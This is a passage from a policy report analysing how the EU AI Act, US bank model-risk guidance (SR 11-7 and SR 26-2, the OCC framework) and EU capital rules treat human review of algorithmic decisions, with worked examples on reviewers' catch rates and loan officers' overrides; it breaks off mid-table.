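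| A narrow procedural task | Sorting university applications by the level applied for, or detecting duplicate files | Scoring documents or labelling them "less useful" |
| Improving the result of finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting decision patterns, or departures from them | Comparing finished eligibility checks with earlier ones | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
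| A preparatory task | Finding the legal provisions that apply | Recommending how to decide the case |

Human involvement can help a provider show that a system fits one of these descriptions. If an official has already written a decision and the program only checks it for contradictions, the official's work is part of the evidence that the program's role is small. But the exception depends on what the program does, so having someone who might catch its mistakes does not qualify a system for it.

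The exception for decision patterns, point (c), comes closest to giving credit for review. It lets the system's output influence or even replace a finished human assessment, provided that "proper human review" comes in between. The Commission sets three limits:

1. The person must have completed the original assessment.
2. The system may only compare that assessment with earlier ones. It may not infer criteria from old decisions and use them to propose a new assessment.
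3. The review that follows must be "meaningful and comprehensive". The reviewer has to consider the system's result together with the facts behind the first assessment, so the system should explain the discrepancy as well as flag it.

An example shows why the review matters. Suppose a benefits office has finished 1,000 decisions to grant or refuse a claim, and a program flags 100 that depart from the usual pattern. Thirty of those are wrong, and the other 70 are right because the claimants' circumstances are unusual. If the office reversed all 100, it would correct 30 errors and create 70. If a reviewer re-examined them, corrected 20 of the 30 and wrongly changed 5 of the 70, the office would have 15 fewer errors.

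Much therefore depends on the word "proper", but the Commission defines it by what the reviewer considers, not by how many of the program's false flags the reviewer rejects. A reviewer who reads every file and then agrees with the program every time might meet the definition while doing as much damage as an automatic reversal.

A system that profiles people cannot use any of the exceptions. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate things like people's health, finances, reliability or performance at work. The Commission's example is a tool that looks for inconsistent hiring decisions and also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, which makes it high-risk even though its main function fits point (c). Taken literally, the rule could also cover a pattern-detecting tool that scores each caseworker's accuracy, though an office could still measure the accuracy of the team as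 a whole.

Providers judge for themselves whether they qualify. They must document their reasoning before selling the system, register it in an EU database, and give the documentation to any national authority that asks. The 2026 amendments to the Act removed the summary of the provider's reasons from the database entry, so an outsider can see that a company relies on point (c) but not what sort of review it has in mind.

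### Three programs in a benefits office

Suppose a public office that decides housing benefit claims is considering three programs. Deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits is an Annex III use.

The first program reads each claim and recommends granting or refusing it, and a caseworker makes the final decision. The caseworker's role doesn't change the program's purpose, so the program is high-risk unless an exception applies, and none does. The program makes a judgement about the claim, so its task is not a narrow procedural one. It runs before the caseworker decides, so there is no finished work for it to improve or compare with a pattern. Its task is not preparatory either, because the Commission considers that a system that produces a specific recommendation "plays a decisive role" in the decision. If the program evaluates the claimant's finances, it is probably profiling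 as well.

The second program finds the relevant law and any internal guidelines, and leaves the assessment to the caseworker. The Commission gives a nearly identical example and says the task could count as preparatory, because the program does not analyse or evaluate the individual claim. The provider can treat the program as not high-risk.

The third program compares finished decisions with earlier ones and passes the discrepancies to a quality reviewer. It could qualify under point (c) if it doesn't profile anyone.

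The line between the first two programs is sensible but harder to apply than it looks. A modern retrieval tool might read the claim to choose which provisions to show, and at some point choosing the law that fits the facts becomes an analysis of the case. If the tool leaves out an exception that would have helped the claimant, the caseworker sees a plausible list with nothing visibly wrong. A reviewer may find this omission harder to catch than a bad recommendation, yet the provider of an exempt tool has no duty under Article 14 to help anyone catch it.

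A provider can't avoid the rules by splitting the first program into parts. If the retrieval tool feeds a second component that scores the claim, and together they materially influence the decision, the Commission would treat the combination as one high-risk system. The same applies to AI agents that pass work to one another.

Unlike the AI Act's high-risk classification, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, does not apply if a person is meaningfully involved in the decision. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that the law authorises. European data protection authorities say a token gesture is not enough, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change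 the result and must consider the relevant data. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The first benefits program is therefore high-risk under the AI Act however careful the caseworker is, but whether Article 22 restricts the office's decisions depends on what the caseworker does.

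### Whether the guidelines are final

The Commission's guidelines on interpreting Article 6 are still a draft. It missed the Act's 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing them and took comments on the May draft until 23 July. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, reports that the Commission promised to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, but there was no sign of one by early December. The final guidelines won't be legally binding, but national authorities will start from them, so a provider who disagrees will need good reasons on file.

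The statement that human involvement has no effect seems likely to remain, since it follows from the structure of Article 6. The details of "proper" review and of preparatory tasks could well change.

### The order in which a provider must reduce risk

Human oversight is one of the requirements that the provider of a high-risk system must meet. Article 9 governs how these requirements fit together. Its amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider to identify and estimate the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to adopt measures against them. The provider must repeat this throughout the system's life, drawing on data from its use after sale.

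The measures have an order:

1. Eliminate or reduce the risk through the system's design, as far as technically feasible.
2. Where appropriate, add measures that mitigate and control the risks that remain.
3. Give deployers the required information and, where appropriate, training.

This order closely resembles the one in the medical device standard ISO 14971. For the program that recommends benefit decisions, the provider might first improve how the program handles claimants with irregular incomes, then hide the recommendation until the caseworker has recorded an independent view, and last add a line to the manual telling caseworkers to be careful. Article 9 doesn't specify where human oversight belongs in this order. These examples suggest it could be the second or third kind of measure, depending on how much of it the provider builds into the product.

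Finally, the provider must judge the residual risk acceptable. That judgement can depend heavily on how well the reviewer performs. Suppose the program is wrong on 5% of claims, the provider accepts a final error rate of up to 3%, and caseworkers wrongly overturn 1% of the program's correct recommendations. If caseworkers catch 60% of the program's errors, the final error rate is 2.95%, and the provider can sell the program. If they catch 40%, the rate is 3.95%, and it can't. The provider could assume either catch rate without having observed any caseworkers.

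### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build the measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable the overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

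- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a button or similar procedure.

In the benefits office, the caseworker would need to know, for instance, that the program does badly with self-employed claimants, and have a way to record a different decision. A stop button would matter less, since the program only makes recommendations.

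These are all abilities, and a caseworker could have every one of them and still approve every wrong recommendation the program makes. Article 14 resembles the review criterion in the US exemption, since both concern what the person is in a position to do. But the US developer avoids regulation by providing the opportunity for review, whereas the EU provider must provide it in addition to meeting requirements for data quality, accuracy, documentation and logs.

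### Two people for biometric identification

Article 14 is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

This requirement is the closest Article 14 comes to specifying an amount of review, though it sets the number of reviewers rather than the share of errors they must catch. The benefit of a second reviewer depends on how independent the two are. If each rejects 60% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, only 16% of false matches get past both (0.4 × 0.4), so the number that the deployer acts on falls by a factor of about 6. But a stranger who closely resembles the person in the database is likely to fool both reviewers. If the second rejects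 only 30% of the false matches that the first missed, 28% get past both (0.4 × 0.7), and the factor drops to about 3.6.

The second check can also cause more true matches to be rejected. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 1% of them, the pair will reject up to 2%. Neither reviewer can identify a wanted person whom the software fails to match, because they never see that image.

EU or national law can waive the rule's second check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. A false match in those fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the waiver is available where catching another error may matter most.

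### What the deployer owes the reviewer

The provider can make oversight possible, but the deployer decides who does it and how many cases they get. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also follow the system's instructions for use and monitor how the system works. Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* suggests that for a recruiting tool, this could mean training HR staff in algorithmic decisions, making it possible to override any automatic rejection, and recording all decisions.

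Article 26 sets no minimum time per case. A caseworker in a benefits office who had to review 200 recommendations in a seven-hour day would have about two minutes for each. A national authority could argue that this is not adequate support, but it would have to base that argument on the general word "support".

The 2026 amendments also weakened a related duty. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Now they must take measures to support the development of that literacy, but they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. Article 26 still requires overseers of high-risk systems to be trained, so a deployer can't rely on the weaker Article 4 duty for them.

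### Whether anyone must measure the catch rate

Articles 9, 14 and 26 do not require the provider or the deployer to measure how many of the system's errors people catch. Article 9 does require testing before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", but only of the AI system. The provider must also state the system's accuracy and describe the oversight measures in the instructions for use. A deployer will therefore know roughly how often the system is wrong and what reviewers are supposed to do about it, but not how many of the errors they catch.

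The logging rules don't fill the gap either. High-risk systems must record events that help identify risks and monitor operation, but Article 12 says that logs must identify the people who verified the results only for remote biometric identification. A provider of a hiring tool could decide that its logs need not show whether a manager accepted or changed each recommendation, and then nobody could calculate an override rate from them.

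Still, a regulator could find grounds in the Act to ask for evidence that oversight works. Article 14 says that people must be able to oversee the system "effectively", which is hard to judge without looking at results. Article 9 also covers risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines to include misuse resulting from predictable human behaviour. If the instructions tell caseworkers to check every recommendation, approving recommendations unread is predictable misuse. On that reading, the provider should estimate how often this will happen and how much harm it will do, which comes close to estimating a catch rate.

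This seems to me a natural reading of the text, but no authority has yet had occasion to enforce it. It would require nothing unusual, since the Commission's own researchers have run an experiment with lending and hiring professionals, and airports routinely insert images of weapons into the scans that baggage screeners check.

### What the draft standards add

Technical standards will supply much of the practical detail. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and the EU lists them in its Official Journal. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, had come out by then. The standards for risk management and human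 oversight were still drafts.

The draft on risk management, prEN 18228, is the less helpful of the two on how much protection is enough. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. The draft has clauses on testing, on the order of risk controls and on verifying that the controls work. If the verification clause applied fully to human oversight, a provider that relied on caseworkers to reduce risk would have to verify that they did, but it would still choose its own target.

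The draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, looks more promising. Its table of contents, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which the German standards body published on 7 August 2026, has one heading for awareness of automation bias and a separate one for "Testing for automation bias". It also has headings for:

- how quickly a person must react, and what to do if real-time intervention is technically infeasible
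- overload and conflict
- limits on residual risk where the provider leaves oversight measures to the deployer
- the independence and competence of people who check biometric matches.

These are the right subjects. Overload affects how carefully a person can check a decision, and independence determines how much a second reviewer adds. The limits on residual risk could matter most, since they might stop a provider from leaving a dangerous fault in the product and relying on the customer's staff to notice it.

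The headings do not show how strict the standard would be. "Testing for automation bias" could mean giving representative users some wrong outputs and reporting how many they accept, or it could mean asking a few users whether they understood a warning. Only the first would produce a catch rate, and that rate would mean little unless the test included enough users and realistic errors. Providers also need not follow the standard if they can show compliance another way.

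### When the duties start

None of the requirements for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses, but the standards and the national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the dates:

- 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits
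- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that need an outside assessment under EU product law.

Systems already on the market get more time to comply, and some may never have to. If a company starts selling a hiring tool before 2 December 2027, the requirements won't apply unless the tool's design changes significantly after that date, and the company can keep selling copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Unchanged benefits software from 2027 could therefore make recommendations for almost three years after the main deadline without meeting Article 14.

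This gives providers an incentive to launch early and avoid changing the design. The effect may be small for software that companies update constantly, but that will depend on what counts as a significant change.

### Medical devices stay under the Act, for now

The 2026 regulation moved machinery to a part of the Act where few provisions apply directly, and required the Commission to write the corresponding requirements into machinery law instead. It did not move medical devices, so from August 2028 a device that counts as high-risk will have to meet Article 14 in addition to EU device law.

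The four exceptions in Article 6(3) apply only to Annex III uses, not to these products. A doctor's review therefore can't take a medical device out of the high-risk class, even under point (c). The antibiotic program that FDA now leaves alone would probably be high-risk in the EU, because European device law generally requires an outside assessment of software that informs treatment decisions.

That could change in part. The regulation lets the Commission limit specific requirements, including those in Articles 9 and 14, for products whose own legislation already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must adopt these rules by 2 August 2027, and they may not lower the overall level of protection. To limit Article 14 for medical devices, the Commission would have to decide whether device law protects patients from errors that a doctor misses at least as well as Article 14 does.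 It is unclear what evidence it would use for that comparison, since Article 14, like FDA's rules, does not require a catch rate.

### Awareness of a bias that the Act does not control

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, but the Act requires only awareness of it. Nobody has to show that the bias is under control, and an overseer who is aware of it can still follow a wrong recommendation.

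In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier object to the Act's focus on providers. Their objection applies to this duty because some causes of the bias lie with the deployer. A software company can display uncertainty clearly, but it can't stop a benefits office from doubling its caseworkers' load or reprimanding them for slow decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that anyone can enforce a duty about awareness, since an authority can check that a warning appears on the screen but can't easily prove what a caseworker was thinking. They ask whether the law should regulate the risk of bias directly, and propose that harmonised standards refer to the state of research on how people work with AI.

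The experiments with clinicians give some support to the worry about awareness. Wrong advice still misled the physicians in Pakistan after their 20-hour course on AI, so even training that most deployers would consider good can leave a large problem.

In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economics institute in Germany, says that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once someone is overseeing it.

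A defender of the Act can reply that Article 14 intends oversight particularly for risks that persist after the other requirements are met. The provider must already have used suitable data, reached an appropriate level of accuracy and tested the system. Even if caseworkers then catch only a third of the remaining errors, there will be fewer errors overall, provided they don't overturn too many correct recommendations. The Act also covers exam marking, border control and surgical robots, and no single catch rate would make sense for all of them.

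I find this reply convincing as a reason to require oversight, but much less convincing as a reason not to measure it. If the last safeguard misses an error, nothing else will catch it. And as the other safeguards make the system more accurate, a reviewer who used to help may start to do harm. The variety of uses is a reason not to set a single number in law, but Article 9 already allows for that variety when it regulates the software. It lets each provider choose thresholds that suit the system's purpose, then requires the provider to test against them. The same approach could work for the people who oversee the system.

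## US bank guidance on model risk: expert challenge to the model, not review of each decision

Bank supervisors in the United States also rely on people to find a model's mistakes, but mainly on people who test the model as a whole. When a bank uses a statistical model to score small-business loan applications, for example, the supervisors have written a good deal about the specialist who checks whether the scores predict default, but very little about the loan officer who approves a single loan after seeing its score.

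### Model risk and effective challenge in 2011

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set out this approach in April 2011 in *Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's covering letter. The guidance defines model risk as the potential for bad consequences from decisions based on "incorrect or misused" model outputs. The model may contain errors, or people may misunderstand the limits of a sound one. For example, a bank could misjudge the risk of lending to farms if it used a model that predicts defaults accurately among shops.

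The guiding principle is effective challenge, which the Federal Reserve describes as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and get the model changed. Effective challenge depends on "incentives, competence, and influence". A validator, the specialist who tests a model independently, has the wrong incentives if her bonus grows with the number of loans. She lacks competence if she can't follow the statistics, and she lacks influence if the head of lending can ignore her report. A loan officer could easily fail all three conditions, since he may earn commission, know no statistics and have power over only one decision at a time.

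SR 11-7 treats human judgement as both a source of model risk and a remedy for it. Developers use their "experience and judgment" to build a model, so validators should check that this judgement is well informed. But a bank that distrusts a model may make cautious adjustments to its output, give the output less weight, or add "compensating controls". A loan officer's approval could be one of those controls, but the letter gives no estimate of how much any of these measures reduces risk.

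### The 2026 replacement, term by term

On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). In its news release, the OCC (2026) presented the change as part of its effort to "reduce unnecessary burden" and promote risk-based examination.

The agencies kept effective challenge, which they now say depends on expertise, independence, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about change. They loosened other parts of the guidance. SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, but banks now choose the frequency. SR 11-7 also said that staff with no role in developing or using a model should generally validate it, whereas the new guidance puts the rigour of the review ahead of the bank's organisational structure.

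The guidance also narrowed model risk to "adverse financial consequences", dropping the earlier reference to a bank's reputation. Under this definition, an officer's review might reduce model risk by saving the bank money, without making its decisions fairer or more accurate for applicants. When a bank wrongly refuses a loan, it loses only the profit on that loan, but the applicant may lose a business. Other laws protect applicants, but this guidance is mostly about the bank's own losses and decisions.

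The table takes the main terms in SR 26-2 and asks what happens to each when an officer reviews every output.

| Term | What it covers | Effect of reviewing each output |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent risk | The model's assumptions and complexity, the quality of its inputs and the limits of its data | None |
| Exposure | How significant the output is to business decisions, measured for example by the size of the portfolio | None if the bank measures portfolio size; arguably lower if officers give the output little weight |
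| Purpose | The nature and importance of the model's job, such as managing financial risk | None |
| Materiality | Exposure and purpose together | Lower only if exposure is lower |
| Validation | Whether the model performs as expected, and where its limits are | None, because it tests the model |
| Outcomes analysis | How the model's outputs compare with what later happened | No credit, though refused loans leave gaps in the data |
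| Ongoing monitoring | Whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change | No credit, though officers may report problems |

The overall size of the risk depends on inherent risk and materiality. Materiality also determines how much work the bank should do. A highly material model warrants "more comprehensive and rigorous oversight", while for an immaterial one the bank may only need to keep it on a list and watch for changes. None of the definitions includes human review of individual outputs as something that lowers risk. A bank could get credit for such review only by arguing that it reduces exposure.

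The agencies accept that material risk can remain after good validation, and say that users benefit from knowing a model's limitations and supplementing its output with "complementary analysis and information". A loan officer who phones an applicant's main customer before approving a loan is supplementing the output in this way. This advice is the closest the agencies come to addressing the officer's role, but they don't say how much of the remaining risk the call removes, or ask the bank to find out.

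The guidance is stricter about expert judgement built into a model than about judgement applied to its output. According to the guidance, if a model's design relies heavily on expert judgement, comparing the model's outputs with real outcomes helps to evaluate "the quality of that judgment". Suppose a bank's officers think restaurants less than two years old are bad risks. If the bank builds that rule into its model, validators should test it against repayment records. If the officers apply the rule by hand after seeing the score, the rule is outside the model and the guidance doesn't call for a test.

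### Two identical credit models

Suppose Bank A and Bank B buy the same credit model, and each uses it on 20,000 similar applications a year. Bank A follows the model's recommendations automatically, while a loan officer at Bank B approves or changes each recommendation. On a plain reading of SR 26-2, both banks have the same model risk because the model's assumptions, data and purpose are the same, as is the size of the portfolio.

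Bank B could still try to bring its officers into the assessment in three places:

- Exposure. It could say that the output matters less because an officer makes the decision. This is a weak argument if the officers nearly always follow the score.
- Use. The agencies warn that even a sound, accurate model can carry high risk if people misuse it. An officer who knows that the developers left farms out of the data can set the score aside when a farmer applies.
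- Controls. When a bank has to use a model before validating it, the agencies suggest controls such as limits on its use or closer monitoring. Bank B could make officer approval a control of this kind.

The agencies set no amount for any of these. Many banks sort their models into risk tiers, and Bank B could move its model down one or two tiers or leave it where it was. Moving it down would be a credit for human review, but the credit would come from the bank's own judgement, not from SR 26-2.

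The right amount of credit could be negative, because officers can also override correct recommendations. Suppose the model makes 1,000 errors in the 20,000 applications, where an error is a loan that defaults or a refusal of an applicant who would have repaid. If Bank B's officers correct 60% of the errors and wrongly override 1% of the correct recommendations, the total falls to 590, a risk reduction factor of 1.7. If they correct only 20% and wrongly override 2%, the total rises to 1,180, more than at Bank A, even though Bank B's description of its controls would be the same in both cases.

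Repayment records would answer only part of the question. If the officers refuse 300 applicants whom the model would have accepted, the bank never learns which of them would have repaid, so it can't tell which refusals were correct. It learns more when officers approve applicants the model would have rejected, because it can see whether those borrowers repay. EU rules require banks that use their own credit ratings to analyse how overridden cases turn out, but SR 26-2 does not.

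### What testing the model can do that an officer can't

The supervisors have a good reason to prioritize expert challenge to the model over review of each decision. One default doesn't show that a credit model was wrong. If a good model scores 100 borrowers at a 3% risk of default, about three of them should default. A validator with thousands of records can see that a group scored at 3% is defaulting at 6%, which an officer who meets the borrowers one at a time would struggle to notice.

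The expert's correction also applies to every later case. Suppose 300 of the model's 1,000 errors occur because it misclassifies the quiet winter months of seasonal firms as a sign of decline. Officers who catch 60% of these errors correct 180 this year and must do so again next year. If a validator finds the fault and gets the developers to remove it without causing others, all 300 errors disappear. With the better officers still reviewing each case, the bank's total falls from 590 errors to 473.

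The officers' risk reduction factor drops from 1.7 to about 1.5 because the improved model leaves fewer errors for them to catch. A bank that credited the officers with reducing risk when the model was new would need to measure their effect again after improving the model.

Validators also miss problems in individual cases, such as a forged tax return or the closure last week of a firm's biggest customer. Model validation and review of individual decisions work better together, and the agencies encourage model users to question methods and report unexpected results. If officers keep overriding the score for seasonal firms, the validator has reason to examine how the model scores those firms, even if nobody yet knows whether the overrides are right.

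The agencies don't quantify effective challenge either, and they don't ask banks to measure how many of a model's faults their validators find. Where a bank's internal audit covers model risk, auditors judge whether the process is rigorous.

### Who and what the guidance leaves out

SR 26-2 has little force even for the models it covers. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although a smaller bank with unusually complex or widespread models may also need it. They say non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", so if Bank B gives its officers generous credit without evidence, an examiner can't criticise it merely for departing from the guidance. Examiners can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

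Examiners may also have less room to raise the matter informally. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports new standards that direct examiners to focus on material financial risks rather than process and documentation. Until loans go bad, a missing study of loan officers' performance could look like a documentation concern.

The largest gap in the guidance is that the agencies exclude generative AI and agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other machine learning, such as a program that turns an applicant's accounts into a default score, but not a language model that reads the business plan and drafts a recommendation for the loan officer. The exclusion applies whether or not anyone reads the draft, so it isn't a credit for human review. However, it means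 the guidance does not cover the products for which banks probably depend most on a person reading the output.

Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) describes the OCC's support for a "measured approach" to generative and agentic AI, with human oversight embedded in banks' workflows. Examiners have begun to ask about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks must face the risks of generative AI with or without guidance.

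The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin accompanying the guidance, said in April that the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future". The request was to cover model risk generally and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. By early December there was no sign of it, and the bulletin's short description of it doesn't mention human review. The agencies made a similar request in 2021, the CFPB's *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which covered governance, risk management and controls. A new request would be an obvious chance to ask banks whether they have ever measured what their reviewers catch.

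### The OCC's framework for its examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC (2026) partly filled the gap with a framework for examiners reviewing banks' use of "super intelligence", a term the OCC adopted after a presidential order and that covers ordinary AI. The framework is aimed mostly at the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. It says a bank's risk classification of a system "may be based on" the potential consequences, how much agency the bank gives the system, and the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that can initiate transactions might be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

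Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises two kinds of oversight. With a "human in the loop", a person reviews and approves an output before it takes effect, which is human review as this report defines it. With a "human on the loop", a person monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. How much human involvement a bank needs may depend on the consequences, the system's autonomy, whether its actions are reversible, and the volume of work.

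The potential credit is a lower risk classification, followed by lighter controls and perhaps less attention from examiners. This credit has no legal force. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework.

Using oversight this way risks circular reasoning. For example, a bank might put an AI agent that refunds disputed card payments in a high tier because mistakes would be serious. That tier calls for staff approval and independent testing. The bank adds staff approval, cites this human oversight, and moves the agent to a lower tier with less testing. It may then drop the test that would have shown whether staff notice bad refunds. The bank could avoid this by first rating the agent as if nobody reviewed it, and lowering the rating only after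 testing the reviewers.

An examiner could reasonably ask a bank to show how often its staff reject bad refunds. One of the framework's six pillars is assurance, which means evidence that controls "continue to operate effectively", and the OCC lists the human in the loop among the controls. The OCC's own example of review is less demanding. It prepared the framework with the help of AI and states in a footnote that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content.

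### Other supervisors

Supervisors abroad differ on whether human involvement should affect the rating. In draft guidelines from November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed that financial institutions rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it. The reliance rating would reflect how much autonomy the AI has and how much people are involved. Canada's banking supervisor, OSFI, lists a model's level of autonomy among the factors for its risk rating in Guideline E-23, which takes effect in May 2027. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority is closer to the US agencies. Under its 2023 statement SS1/23, banks sort models by materiality and complexity.

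None of the three sets a figure for how much human review reduces risk. Autonomy is also an imperfect measure of review. A system that can't lend without an officer's approval has little formal autonomy, even if the officer approves every loan. If the rating drops because approval is required, the bank gets credit for giving the officer an opportunity to review, much as the developer of exempt decision-support software does in the United States.

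### Whether banks should decide for themselves

One argument for letting banks decide how much human review reduces risk is that their work varies. The agencies point out that similar models can carry different risks at two banks, and the same is true of loan officers. If supervisors let every bank halve its assessed risk for having an officer, a bank whose officers make things worse would get the same reduction as one whose officers help. Banks also hold the repayment data and pay for their own bad loans. *Fed's Bowman* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, thinks banks should decide for themselves how best to use new technology. She has also called for lighter requirements on smaller institutions (Randall, 2026, *Fed's Bowman pushes for lighter-touch AI oversight at smaller firms*).

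Discretion can also leave banks unsure what their supervisors want. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), in a comment on AI regulation to the White House science office, wrote of barriers created by "a lack of regulatory clarity". State supervisors, who oversee about 79% of US banks, have offered more detail. Their umbrella group has published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

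The case for discretion is strongest where the bank loses money from a mistake. Bank B has good reason to find out if its officers are approving loans that default. It has less reason to investigate refusals, because the harm falls mostly on applicants and the evidence never appears in the bank's accounts. The bank also benefits from trusting its officers' judgment, because a lower tier means less validation work.

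Critics of the lighter approach mostly object to its gaps in accountability and enforcement. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* asks whether a bank could immediately name the person accountable for each AI agent in its critical processes. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants the agencies to scrap their limits on criticising banks, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

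However, naming an accountable person wouldn't show that anyone catches errors. The more basic objection is that a bank may decide how much its reviewers reduce risk, benefit from the answer and never test it. Supervisors could fix this without setting a universal figure for how much review reduces risk. Only a bank that lowers a model's risk rating because of its reviewers would have to produce evidence about their decisions, as it already should for expert judgement built into the model.

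## Overrides in lending, hiring and courts: an EU banking rule and the evidence

EU law requires banks to check how their loan officers' overrides turned out, at least if they use their own rating models to calculate how much capital they need. US guidance on model risk doesn't include such a check. Researchers have followed up the decisions of people who can overrule an algorithm in lending, hiring, bail hearings and child protection. They found that some of these people corrected the algorithm's mistakes, while others mostly added their own.

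### What the EU rule requires

A bank must fund part of its lending with capital, such as shareholders' money, so that it can absorb losses. An EU bank can use its own models to calculate how much capital it needs, if its supervisor gives permission. These models put each borrower in a grade with an estimated probability of default, such as 2% a year. Lending to borrowers in better grades generally requires less capital, so an officer who moves a borrower up a grade usually lowers the bank's requirement.

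Article 174 of the Capital Requirements Regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), requires banks to complement their models with human judgement and oversight. The people who review the models' ratings must try to find and limit "errors associated with model weaknesses" and must consider relevant information that the models leave out.

Article 172(3) then asks for evidence. Its wording appears in a question that a bank put to the European Banking Authority, or EBA, which writes guidelines for EU banks. The bank must:

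- document when people may override the inputs or outputs of the rating process, and who approves this
- record the overrides and the people responsible
- "analyse the performance of the exposures whose assignments have been overridden", including separately for each responsible person.

An exposure is, roughly, a loan or other commitment on which the bank could lose money. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1623 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) amended other parts of both articles but did not change these duties. Most of its amendments have applied since 1 January 2025.

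In its guidelines, the EBA distinguishes overriding a model's input, such as correcting a firm's revenue, from overriding its output, such as changing the firm's grade (reproduced in Better Regulation's *Human judgement in the application of risk parameters*, 2017). It also tells banks to analyse how human judgement affects a model's performance (reproduced in Better Regulation's *Human judgement in estimation of risk parameters*).

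The rule accepts human review as a required safeguard, but a bank doesn't get a lower capital requirement merely for having a reviewer, and Article 172(3) sets no minimum standard for the reviewer's results. Bad overrides can still cost the bank money, because the EBA says banks should generally estimate each grade's default rate from the borrowers in it after overrides. Suppose the model puts 1,000 firms in the 2% grade and 20 default. Officers move another 200 firms into the grade, and 12 of those default. The grade's default rate is now 32 out of 1,200, or about 2.7%, and if that persists, the bank will need more capital for every firm in the grade.

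An EU bank that can't account for its officers' overrides has to assume more risk in its estimates, which can also cost it money. The bank that wrote to the EBA argued that it couldn't apply past overrides to a completely new model. The EBA replied that if the old grades are unavailable or no longer suitable, the bank should treat this as a deficiency, adjust for it where possible and add a margin of conservatism to its estimates.

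### How to analyse overrides

Suppose a model puts a group of firms in a grade with a 4% default rate. Three officers override the model, moving some of the firms up to a 2% grade and others down to an 8% grade. The bank then counts defaults over the following year.

| Officer | Override | Firms | Defaults expected at the model's grade | Defaults expected at the officer's grade | Actual defaults |
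|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Up, from 4% to 2% | 500 | 20 | 10 | 9 |
| B | Up, from 4% to 2% | 500 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| C | Up, from 4% to 2% | 500 | 20 | 10 | 24 |
| C | Down, from 4% to 8% | 500 | 20 | 40 | 22 |

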